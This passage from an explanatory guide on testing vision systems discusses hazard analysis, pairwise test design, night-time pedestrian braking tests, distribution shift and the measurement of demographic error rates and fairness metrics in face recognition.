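Someone could work through all 947 entries in this checklist and easily miss a shortcut that a learned system uses. Zendel and Murschitz's team defined a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information, such as glare, blur or darkness, and a shortcut usually involves no loss. The chest drain in an X-ray is perfectly visible, and the problem is that the model relies on it. A team therefore also needs to ask what else tends to appear alongside the thing it wants to detect.

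### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Carmakers have a standard for this kind of problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as its designers intended but cannot cope with the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. (A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers parts that break.) ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are for the invented detector:

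| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Pedestrians on a dry day, which the team has tested | Night in the rain, where the team has measured a 40% error rate |
| Unknown | A situation nobody has considered, which the detector handles well | A situation nobody has considered, in which the detector misses people |

The developers' job is to shrink both hazardous categories. They can address a known hazard by improving the system or restricting where it operates. To find unknown hazards, they analyse the system, as in a HAZOP, and drive it in varied traffic, hoping to encounter what the analysis missed. Each scenario they find moves to the top row, and they can then measure and address it.

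Nobody can list what belongs in the bottom row, so the developers have to argue from indirect evidence that it contains little that is dangerous. The standard also calls for test data that approximates the real world well, but it gives little practical guidance on collecting it.

Scenarios classed as "known and not hazardous" also deserve some suspicion. A team classes a scenario this way because the system passed a test, but the test used a particular dummy, clothing and lighting, and the system may fail with others.

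### How many scenes to test

Eight factors with four levels each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. If staging and filming each one took fifteen minutes, covering them all would take almost two years of continuous work.

Software testers have a standard way to cut this down, called pairwise coverage. They assume that most failures depend on one condition or on two conditions together, and they choose scenes so that every pair of levels appears at least once. A small example shows how this works. With three factors of two levels each, there are eight combinations, but four scenes cover every pair:

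| Scene | Time | Road | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Plain |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Reflective |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Reflective |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Plain |

Day and night each appear with both wet and dry roads and with both kinds of clothing. Wet and dry roads also each appear with both kinds of clothing.

Among the eight factors in the detector's list, light and weather have four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels. One scene can show only one of those pairs, so the team needs at least 16 scenes. Sixteen scenes are enough to cover every pair for up to five four-level factors. Eight factors need a few more, and a standard published design covers them in 32 scenes, with each pair appearing in exactly two. The same 32 scenes can also cover country as a ninth factor, although adding it raises the number of possible combinations to 262,144.

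Using fewer scenes leaves some combinations of conditions untested. In the small example, no scene shows someone in reflective clothing on a wet road at night, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three conditions. The eight factors have 3,584 possible combinations of three levels. Each scene includes 56 of them, so 32 scenes can include at most 1,792, or half. They can include at most an eighth of the combinations of four levels.

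Two scenes are also too few to estimate an error rate well. A detector that fails 40% of the time at night in the rain has a 36% chance of getting both scenes right. If it fails in one, any of the 28 pairs of conditions in that scene could be responsible, and the team has to film the scene again, changing one factor at a time.

Pairwise coverage is therefore best as a first sweep. A sensible team would then test every combination of the two or three factors it most suspects of interacting, repeating each test several times. Simulated weather can partly substitute for conditions that are hard to film on demand, such as fog (see the section on generated images and simulated scenes).

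### Reflective clothing and pedestrian braking

Many new cars can brake automatically for a pedestrian. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has found that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have almost no effect on dark roads. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, by IIHS researchers Kidd and Spivey (2025), tested whether more visible clothing or better street lighting would help.

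The researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. They varied the side it crossed from, its clothing (black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints) and the street lighting. The lighting was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, the level US authorities recommend for crossings. They tested all 24 combinations with low-beam headlights, plus two with high beams.

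| Car | Test runs | Runs that hit the dummy | Average reduction in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda but was usually going more slowly when it did, so which car looks worse depends on whether we compare the number of collisions or the speed at impact. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the cars that kept hitting the dummy had both.

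The average reductions in speed with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), show what the overall rates conceal:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
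| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, with reflective strips at 10 lux.

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the reflective strips. Strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a person, and road workers wear similar ones. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright pieces instead of a human shape, but they did not test this.

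The Mazda's results also show why it is risky to vary one factor at a time. The reflective jacket increased the reduction in speed from 30% to 53% on an unlit road, but decreased it from 84% to 62% at 20 lux. Testing the jacket under only one kind of lighting could have led to the conclusion that it helps or that it hurts, depending on the lighting chosen.

Headlight settings also affect braking. On an unlit road with the dummy in black, the Honda slowed by 0% on low beams and 40% on high beams, while the Mazda slowed by 30% and 68%. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reported that in an earlier round of tests, even most cars with the second-best rating struggled on low beams.

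The researchers stopped testing a combination once two consecutive runs gave a clear result, so most combinations had only two runs, and each percentage in the table is based on about four runs. The difference between 95% and 62% for the Honda and white clothing could easily be noise. The zeros for reflective strips are much more convincing, because they recur at every lighting level in both cars.

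The CR-V had previously earned the second-best rating in IIHS's standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Because the test used only that outfit, a carmaker that tuned its system to pass would have had no reason to try another. A hazard checklist might have helped, since one of the published CV-HAZOP entries is an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, whose glare makes it hard to recognise.

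The strips in the IIHS test were on black clothes, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright yellow or orange. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) filled that gap. AAA, the American motoring organisation, dressed a dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that US standards specify for road workers. It tested four cars from 2024 and 2025 at 25 mph, five times in each condition, with low beams and no street lighting at night. The table gives the number of runs out of five in which the car avoided the dummy:

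| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, high-visibility clothing helped the Malibu and the Tesla and made no difference to the Camry. The Accord responded in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, but when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, it gave no warning and did not brake in any of five runs. Across all four cars, the clothing raised the number of successful runs from 12 to 13 out of 20, so anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that it was harmless.

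Five runs is a small sample. Even if clothing made no difference to the Accord, all three of its responses would fall in the ordinary-clothes runs about one time in twelve. Chance is a less likely explanation because another Honda, the CR-V, had also failed to respond to a reflective jacket in the IIHS test.

The Tesla did slightly worse by day than at night. In the daytime runs with ordinary clothes, it warned the driver but never applied the emergency brakes, and it hit the dummy twice at about 26 km/h. A team that assumed daylight was easy and tested only at night would have missed this. Systems are improving quickly. In 2019, earlier versions of these four models hit the dummy in all 16 of AAA's night runs.

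### Other countries, homes, cameras and clinics

To test a vision system in a new place, a team usually has to collect images there and compare the results, because a car company can't recreate a foreign city on a test track the way it can test clothing by dressing a dummy.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (de Vries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested commercial recognition services on photographs of household objects from homes around the world with known household incomes. Accuracy was about 10 points lower in homes with less than $50 a month than in those with more than $3,500, and 15–20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Some objects, such as dish soap, look different across homes, and others appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

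Better models have not closed the performance gap between world regions. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested nearly 100 models and found gaps of 7–20 points even in models trained on very large collections of captioned web images. The gap was more than three times as large in the best models as in the weakest, because weak models do badly everywhere. A rising average therefore doesn't show that the gap is closing.

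Accuracy on objects in unusual poses has improved. For ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 test photographs that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released in 2019, people photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions about how to turn the object, which room to use and where to hold the camera. Some photographs show chairs on their backs or pans on beds. Models that did well on ordinary photographs were 40–45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet. Two years later, OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, got 72% of the ObjectNet photographs right, while an older model that was as accurate as CLIP on ordinary photographs got 33%. A team therefore can't assume either that a weakness reported in one generation of models will persist in the next or that it will disappear.

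Moving a system to a new camera or hospital can reduce its performance as much. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of test sets that hold out whole places instead of individual images. One contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Its main score averages performance over species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 100. The standard model scored 47 on new photographs from cameras it had trained on and 31 on photographs from new cameras. By 2023, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues had raised these scores to 60 and 46 by adapting CLIP, but the gap had only narrowed from 16 points to 14.

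In the medical part of WILDS, a model looks for tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. It was right on 93% of held-out images from the hospitals that supplied its training images and on 70% of those from a new hospital.

Some conditions of use become clear only when someone watches people work. A Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had done well in studies with good photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in 11 Thai clinics, based on observations there. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess. Many nurses took photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the images came out dim. When the system rejected an image, it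 advised the patient to see a specialist, which could mean a long trip, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

Refusing bad images was a failure for the clinics, even though it is usually safer than guessing and doesn't count as an error in a table of right and wrong answers. It would have helped to include room lighting and internet speed in the list of conditions. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues reported good results from 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists, with about the same rate of false positives.

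### A condition missing from the list

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The car was on an approved route, in permitted weather and within its speed limit. The NTSB obtained the car's data, which show what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it changed the label repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never to "pedestrian". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as standing still or as traffic moving along the next lane, and did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second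 pause before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car was still going 39 mph when it hit her.

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could recognise people on foot and sometimes predict from their movement that they were about to cross, but it did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for anyone away from a crosswalk. This missing condition was only part of the cause. The NTSB mainly blamed the safety operator, who was looking at her phone, but also Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and that system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

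A longer list of lighting and weather conditions would not have helped, because the sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. The designers' assumptions about how people would behave were incomplete. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem. In most of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents on record, another vehicle had run into the test car, and no test car had hit a pedestrian.

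Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing mid-block, and their training covered jaywalkers, but the software did not account for them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its label changes. The easiest way to improve a list of conditions may be to ask the people who already use the system, or who do the same job without it, what they see in an ordinary week.

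Most developers may not look for missing conditions unless prompted. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build machine learning systems at 17 organisations. They asked each one to imagine deciding whether the same room-recognition model was ready for use by blind people. According to the task description, the training images came from the web. The sample images were bright and professional, but the interviewers stressed that users would take their own pictures at home.

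Most participants began with the accuracy figures and the errors in front of them. Only two, both with long experience of computer vision, worried that users' pictures would differ from the training images. One pointed out that photographs taken on a phone on a cloudy day would be much darker. Several others weren't concerned because they would try to collect representative training images. Only six raised the possibility of mistakes made with high confidence. Three-quarters of the more experienced participants didn't discuss searching for failures that weren't already visible until the interviewer brought it up.

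The participants spent an hour talking about an imaginary model rather than months working on a real one, and the 18 of them, recruited largely through the researchers' contacts, may not be typical. But the interviewer gave them strong hints, and a real project may have no interviewer to do that. One participant did point out that what counts as a dining room or a kitchen depends on whose home it is, a condition that no weather or camera checklist would contain.

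## Measuring error rates for different groups of people

The list of conditions for the hypothetical pedestrian detector left out differences between pedestrians, such as age, sex and skin colour. Testers already know to compare these groups, so failures that affect some groups more than others usually stay unknown only because nobody has labelled the people in the test images or counted the errors for each group.

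A team first chooses the groups and obtains a label for each person, with that person's consent. It sets the threshold to the value the system will use in practice, calculates the rate of each kind of error for each group, with an uncertainty range, and compares the groups. The team needs only images, labels and the system's answers, so it can test a closed system without access to the model. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) points out that many police forces buy such systems.

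### Gender Shades and combined groups

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial services that guess whether a face is male or female. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist helped to label each person's skin type, and the researchers divided the types into lighter and darker. These are the error rates they found:

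| Service | Everyone | Women | Darker skin | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Someone who compared only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would have found a problem but underestimated it. For Face++, the single comparison by skin type would also have been misleading, because the service got only 0.7% of darker-skinned men wrong. Its errors were concentrated among women, and above all among darker-skinned women. (The section on independent audits covers how the companies responded.)

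The study tested gender classification, not face recognition. A gender classifier sorts one picture into a category, while a face recognition system compares two pictures and scores how alike they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that developers submit. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that people widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. Their complaint about the citations is fair, but it doesn't weaken the study's finding.

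The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. NIST's tables use five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, which makes 50 groups. NIST has millions of photographs, but a company with 2,000 test subjects would have only 40 in each group on average, and far fewer in some.

### Skin-tone scales, self-report and country of birth

*Gender Shades* used the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in the 1970s to help choose doses of ultraviolet treatment. It sorts people into six types by how easily their skin burns and tans, which a camera can't record. The scale began with four types, all for white skin, and the types for brown and black skin came later, so it makes few distinctions among darker tones. In 2021, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues compared Fitzpatrick types with readings from a calibrated instrument and found that the types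 were a poor guide to skin colour.

The Monk scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades. Google published it in 2022 for this kind of testing. An annotator picks the shade that best matches the person in the picture. That shade is closer to what a camera records, but the same face can look two shades darker indoors than in sunlight. Google's researchers found that annotators in different parts of the world applied the scale differently, and they recommended using several varied annotators per image.

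People can also state their own race or ethnicity. Self-reported categories respect how people see themselves, and they are often the ones that discrimination law uses. But the same category can mean different things in different countries. "Asian" usually suggests South Asian in Britain and East Asian in the United States, and many face recognition systems have quite different error rates for these two groups.

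NIST mostly uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, because travel and immigration photographs come with that information. To make the stand-in reasonable, NIST picks countries with little recent long-distance migration, which rules out France, Britain and the United States. It is still coarse, since NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) lists eight ethnic groups in Nigeria alone, and NIST pools Nigeria with its neighbours to get enough images. Grother and colleagues decided against estimating skin tone with software, because the software might itself make more errors on some groups.

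The best label for grouping people depends on the suspected cause of the errors. If a team worries that a camera underexposes dark skin, it needs measured skin tone, ideally from an instrument. If it worries that the training images included few people from West Africa, region of birth or ancestry is more useful. Two groups with the same skin tone can have very different faces, and a comparison by tone alone would miss a failure on one of them.

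### Test sets made for the purpose

For years researchers took faces from the web. IBM built its 2019 *Diversity in Faces* collection, meant for fairness research, from nearly a million Flickr photographs without asking the people in them. Newer test sets vary in how far they rely on the people pictured:

| Test set | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations (Meta, 2021) | 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid participants | Participants gave age and gender, and annotators judged skin type |
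| Casual Conversations v2 (Meta, 2023) | 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries | Participants gave most attributes, and annotators judged skin tone on both scales |
| FACET (Meta, 2023) | About 32,000 licensed images showing 50,000 people | Annotators judged everything by eye |
| FHIBE (Sony AI, 2025) | 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas | Participants described themselves |

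FACET covers far more people than FHIBE, in ordinary scenes and many occupations, but its labels for age, gender presentation and skin tone record annotators' perceptions. Sony paid FHIBE's participants, told them what the images were for, and lets them withdraw later.

Detailed labels can also help explain a gap. Some models Sony tested were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Because FHIBE also records hairstyles, the researchers could trace part of this gap to the greater variety of hairstyles among those people. A developer can act on that finding much more easily than on the gap alone.

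Asking for consent makes collection slow and expensive, so these sets are small. FHIBE averages about 24 people per country. It can support comparisons between large groups, but it provides little evidence about a system's error rate on a narrow group such as Kenyan women over 60.

### Putting a range on each rate

Suppose a system makes 3 errors among 50 people in one group. The measured rate is 6%, but another 50 people would probably have given a different figure. The simplest textbook range, 6% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 50), runs from −0.6% to 12.6%, and an error rate can't be negative. A formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson works better for small groups:

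(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. With p = 0.06 and n = 50, this gives (0.098 ± 0.076) / 1.077, or about 2% to 16%.

If the system also made 30 errors among 1,000 people in a larger group, its error rate there would be 3%, with a range of 2.1% to 4.3%. The smaller group's rate is twice as high, but the data are consistent with both no difference and a fivefold one. If the smaller group's results were instead 60 errors among 1,000 people, its range would shrink to 4.7% to 7.6%, and the team could be confident that the two rates differ.

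Sometimes a group's sample is too small to justify reporting an error rate. In its tests of iris recognition, NIST modelled misses in over 311,000 searches but for this reason left out people recorded as neither male nor female, and every race except black and white. The error rates for those groups therefore remain unmeasured, and only collecting more images can change that.

Wilson's formula assumes that errors are independent, so ten photographs of one person can't be counted as if they showed ten different people. Face comparison makes the problem worse, because testers pair every photograph with many others. Five hundred people give 124,750 possible pairs, but one man with an unusually common kind of face may account for dozens of the false matches. Conti and Clémençon show in *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* that the ordinary bootstrap, a popular way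 to get a range by repeatedly resampling the data, isn't valid here either, and they propose a corrected version.

### Pedestrians and skin disease

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported in 2019 that standard detectors were about five percentage points worse at finding pedestrians with darker skin than those with lighter skin. Neither the time of day nor whether pedestrians were partly hidden explained the gap.

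Li, Chen and colleagues later tested eight detectors on four public collections of street images, using their own labels for the pedestrians. The share of children the detectors missed was 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults they missed. The first version of the study, in 2023, also reported a 7.5-point gap between darker and lighter skin, but the summary of the revised version omits that figure and emphasizes age. They had 20,115 labels for age and only 3,513 for skin tone, presumably because skin tone is hard to judge in a small, distant figure. The evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults is therefore much stronger than the evidence on skin tone.

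Some of the gap in error rates between children and adults must come from size. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres appears about as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. Comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels would show whether anything else about children, such as their proportions or the way they move, also makes them harder to detect. The cause affects the choice of repair, since a sharper camera would help with size but more training images of children might not. Whatever the cause, the total gap is what matters most for children's safety.

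Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin conditions from Stanford's clinics, each with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. They matched the patients with the lightest and darkest skin on age, sex and type of diagnosis, so that differences in illness would not explain the results. They then tested three published models for detecting malignant growths.

All three models did much worse than in their original evaluations, and worse on dark skin than on light. ModelDerm detected 41% of the malignant cases on the lightest skin and 12% on the darkest. Those percentages come from about 20 of 49 cases and 6 of 48, so the 95% ranges are roughly 28–55% and 6–25%, which don't overlap. DeepDerm detected 69% on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest.

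Further training on some of the new images closed the gap between light and dark skin, which suggests that the models' earlier training images largely caused it. Dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye were also less accurate on dark skin. Many image collections use such judgements as ground truth, so testing a model on them could understate its errors on dark skin.

Accurate software doesn't necessarily help everyone equally. In 2024 Groh and colleagues asked 389 dermatologists and 459 general doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Both groups were four points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from a model that was about equally accurate on all skin tones made both groups more accurate overall, but widened the gap among the general doctors. Measuring the model alone would have missed this. (Pulse oximeters, which shine light through the skin, also have errors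 that vary with skin tone, as the section on monitoring after release describes.)

### False matches and false non-matches

Evaluating face recognition requires two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

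Operators nearly always use one threshold for everybody, since they can't know in advance who will stand in front of the system. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false match rate, and then compare only the misses. This completely hides the differences in false matches. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) says that the international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, also recommends a single threshold. The paper reports results with separate thresholds only for comparison with older work, and warns that they make a system look fairer than it is. Testers should also use the same threshold as the operator, as the UK police's search tool illustrates (see independent audits).

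The false match rate also depends on which strangers are paired. Random pairing makes the rate misleadingly low because it includes easy pairs, such as a young woman and an old man. Grother and colleagues cite a Homeland Security study in which the rate rose about a hundredfold when the researchers paired people of the same age, sex and race. NIST's main tables compare people of the same sex, age band and region.

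The two errors also have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on image quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of poor lighting, which can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a fixed-height camera, which photographs very tall or short people at an angle. These errors affect particular groups but are caused by the photography, so better lighting or a second attempt will often fix them.

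False matches occur even with excellent portraits, so a better camera won't prevent them. They arise when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, perhaps because its training images included too few people from the first group for it to learn to tell them apart. Some critics argue that NIST's clean images make its tests too easy. NIST replies that these false matches occur without poor photographs, and that poor quality may increase or reduce the differences between groups, depending on the algorithm. That reply holds for false matches, but the critics have a point about misses, since a busy shop entrance will produce worse pictures than a visa office.

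### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US police mugshots and pictures from visa applications, immigration applications, and border crossings.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among people from Eastern Europe. They were two to five times as common among women as among men, and more common among children and the elderly than among the middle-aged.

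Several algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. That fits the idea that training images are responsible, though the researchers didn't see those images or try to establish causes.

Misses, or false non-matches, followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest miss rates of any group in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others in the border photographs. Police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to work for all races, while border officers take pictures in a hurry. A buyer who had read only the mugshot results would not have expected the higher miss rates at the border.

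An extreme error rate for one group may come from the test data, so it is worth checking the images before blaming the model. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, notes in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. The association suspects labelling errors or differences in how the photographs were taken. If some people appear in the records under two names, for example, the tester will count correct matches between their photographs as false.

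### Recent results for named algorithms

Some of the best search algorithms in 2019 had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. NIST says some other developers have since reduced these differences, but leading algorithms still generally distribute errors unevenly. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes the September 2026 results the same way.

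*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives figures for the algorithm innovatrics_011 at a threshold meant to produce one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The two rates for women are from NIST's 2025 slides, for the same algorithm and threshold.

| People compared, by country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Men aged 20–35, Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Men aged 20–35, India | 1 in 3,700 |
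| Men aged 20–35, Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Men aged 20–35, Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Men aged 20–35, Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |
| Women aged 20 or under, Kenya | 1 in 200 |
| Women over 65, Nigeria | 1 in 72 |

The last rate is over 300 times the first. Another NIST chart puts the rate for the Polish men at 1 in 16,000, which would make the ratio about 220, so the exact multiple is unreliable. Either way, the rates differ greatly between groups, and age and sex matter here at least as much as region. For another algorithm that Grother shows, mt_003, the worst rate among people from six countries was about 1 in 150, at a threshold set for the same overall rate.

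Algorithms differ greatly in how much their error rates vary between groups. In one of NIST's search tests, one algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women, while another's rate for every group was within three times the rate for East European women. The database in that test held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more opportunities for false matches among East Asian women. Dividing the first algorithm's ratio by 3.4 still leaves a difference of about 60 times.

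Age affects misses too. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, searching a database of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture dated from ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. It did best on people aged 30 to 60. Good photography can't prevent these misses, because the faces have changed. An agency that keeps teenagers' photographs for a decade could measure how often they lead to misses before relying on them, and replace them sooner.

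### Whether small gaps matter

The Security Industry Association argues that large ratios between error rates mislead when the rates are tiny. In one of its examples, an algorithm falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of black women and 0.01% of pairs of white men, a tenfold difference between two very low rates. The association adds that many databases are small, such as a list of the 250 passengers on a flight, and that in police investigations a person reviews the candidate matches.

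This is mostly right for unlocking a phone. Few strangers try, and at a false match rate of 0.1% the phone still rejects 999 in 1,000 of them. In a search, however, the system compares each face with everyone in the database. If the comparisons are independent, a stranger's chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the database who belong to the stranger's group. With the association's figures and 250 such people, the chance is 2.5% for a white man and 22% for a black woman. An operator could choose a stricter threshold for searches, but that would not necessarily shrink the ratio between the groups.

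NIST gives a similar example with a larger database, which holds 80,000 men and 20,000 women. The false match rate is 1 in 10 million for men and 1 in 100,000 for women, and the system never matches a man to a woman or a woman to a man. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women who aren't in the database walk past the camera, the system raises about 8 false alarms for the men and 200 for the women, even though women are a minority in the database.

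This arithmetic fails for search software that doesn't compare the face with each entry separately. A few such algorithms keep false alarms roughly constant as the database grows. The only way to find out whether an algorithm does this is to test the search itself.

The argument about human review also looks weaker now. The association wrote that US police had used face recognition for over a decade without it contributing to a mistaken arrest. Grother's slides show two men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches. These two cases show that a human check can fail, but not how often it fails or whether either error had to do with race. Grother and colleagues agree that when a search returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, differences in the algorithm's false positive rate are irrelevant, so the accuracy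 of the person reviewing the list becomes crucial.

To judge the practical effect of a ratio or percentage, a team also needs to know how many people it applies to. Multiplying each group's false alarm rate by the number of people from that group whom the system will search in a day gives the number it will wrongly flag. When a stadium checks tens of thousands of fans against a watchlist, nearly everyone is innocent, so false alarms fall on bystanders. Misses matter more at a boarding gate, where nearly everyone has a ticket. If one group would get too many false alarms, NIST advises setting the threshold by the group with the highest rate. The other groups then get a stricter threshold than they need, which causes more misses.

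### Why fairness measures disagree

Buyers often want a single measure of how evenly a system treats people, and NIST publishes several. The worst-to-best ratio is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. Another measure divides the highest rate by the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of the product of their rates. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is in its usual form the average difference between two groups' rates divided by twice the average rate, so 0 means identical rates and 1 is the maximum.

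The following invented systems show how these can conflict. The group columns give false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst-to-best ratio | Worst over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

System A is at least as good as B for every group, but the worst-to-best ratio ranks A below B because A does exceptionally well on group 1. The other two measures rank A above B. All three measures give a perfect score to C, which is the worst system for every group.

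NIST was aware of this difficulty when it reviewed the available measures in 2022. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST found none perfectly suited and leaned towards the comparison with the geometric mean. Another weakness of the worst-to-best ratio is that it uses the two most extreme results, so chance alone will inflate it if the groups are small.

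Measures based on plain differences have the opposite bias. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, an early proposal, combines the largest gap between groups in false match rates with the largest gap in false non-match rates. Suppose false match rates range from 0.001% to 0.1% between groups, a hundredfold ratio, and false non-match rates range from 1% to 3%. With equal weights, the gap in false non-match rates contributes about 20 times as much to the score, so the hundredfold ratio barely affects it.

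The testing company Fime compared 19 fairness measures. Its *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that they can lead to different conclusions and suggests choosing one according to the type of bias being tested. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) also finds that measures give inconsistent assessments of face recognition models, and proposes an index of how much they disagree. The index could warn a buyer not to rely on one score, but it can't show which score to believe.

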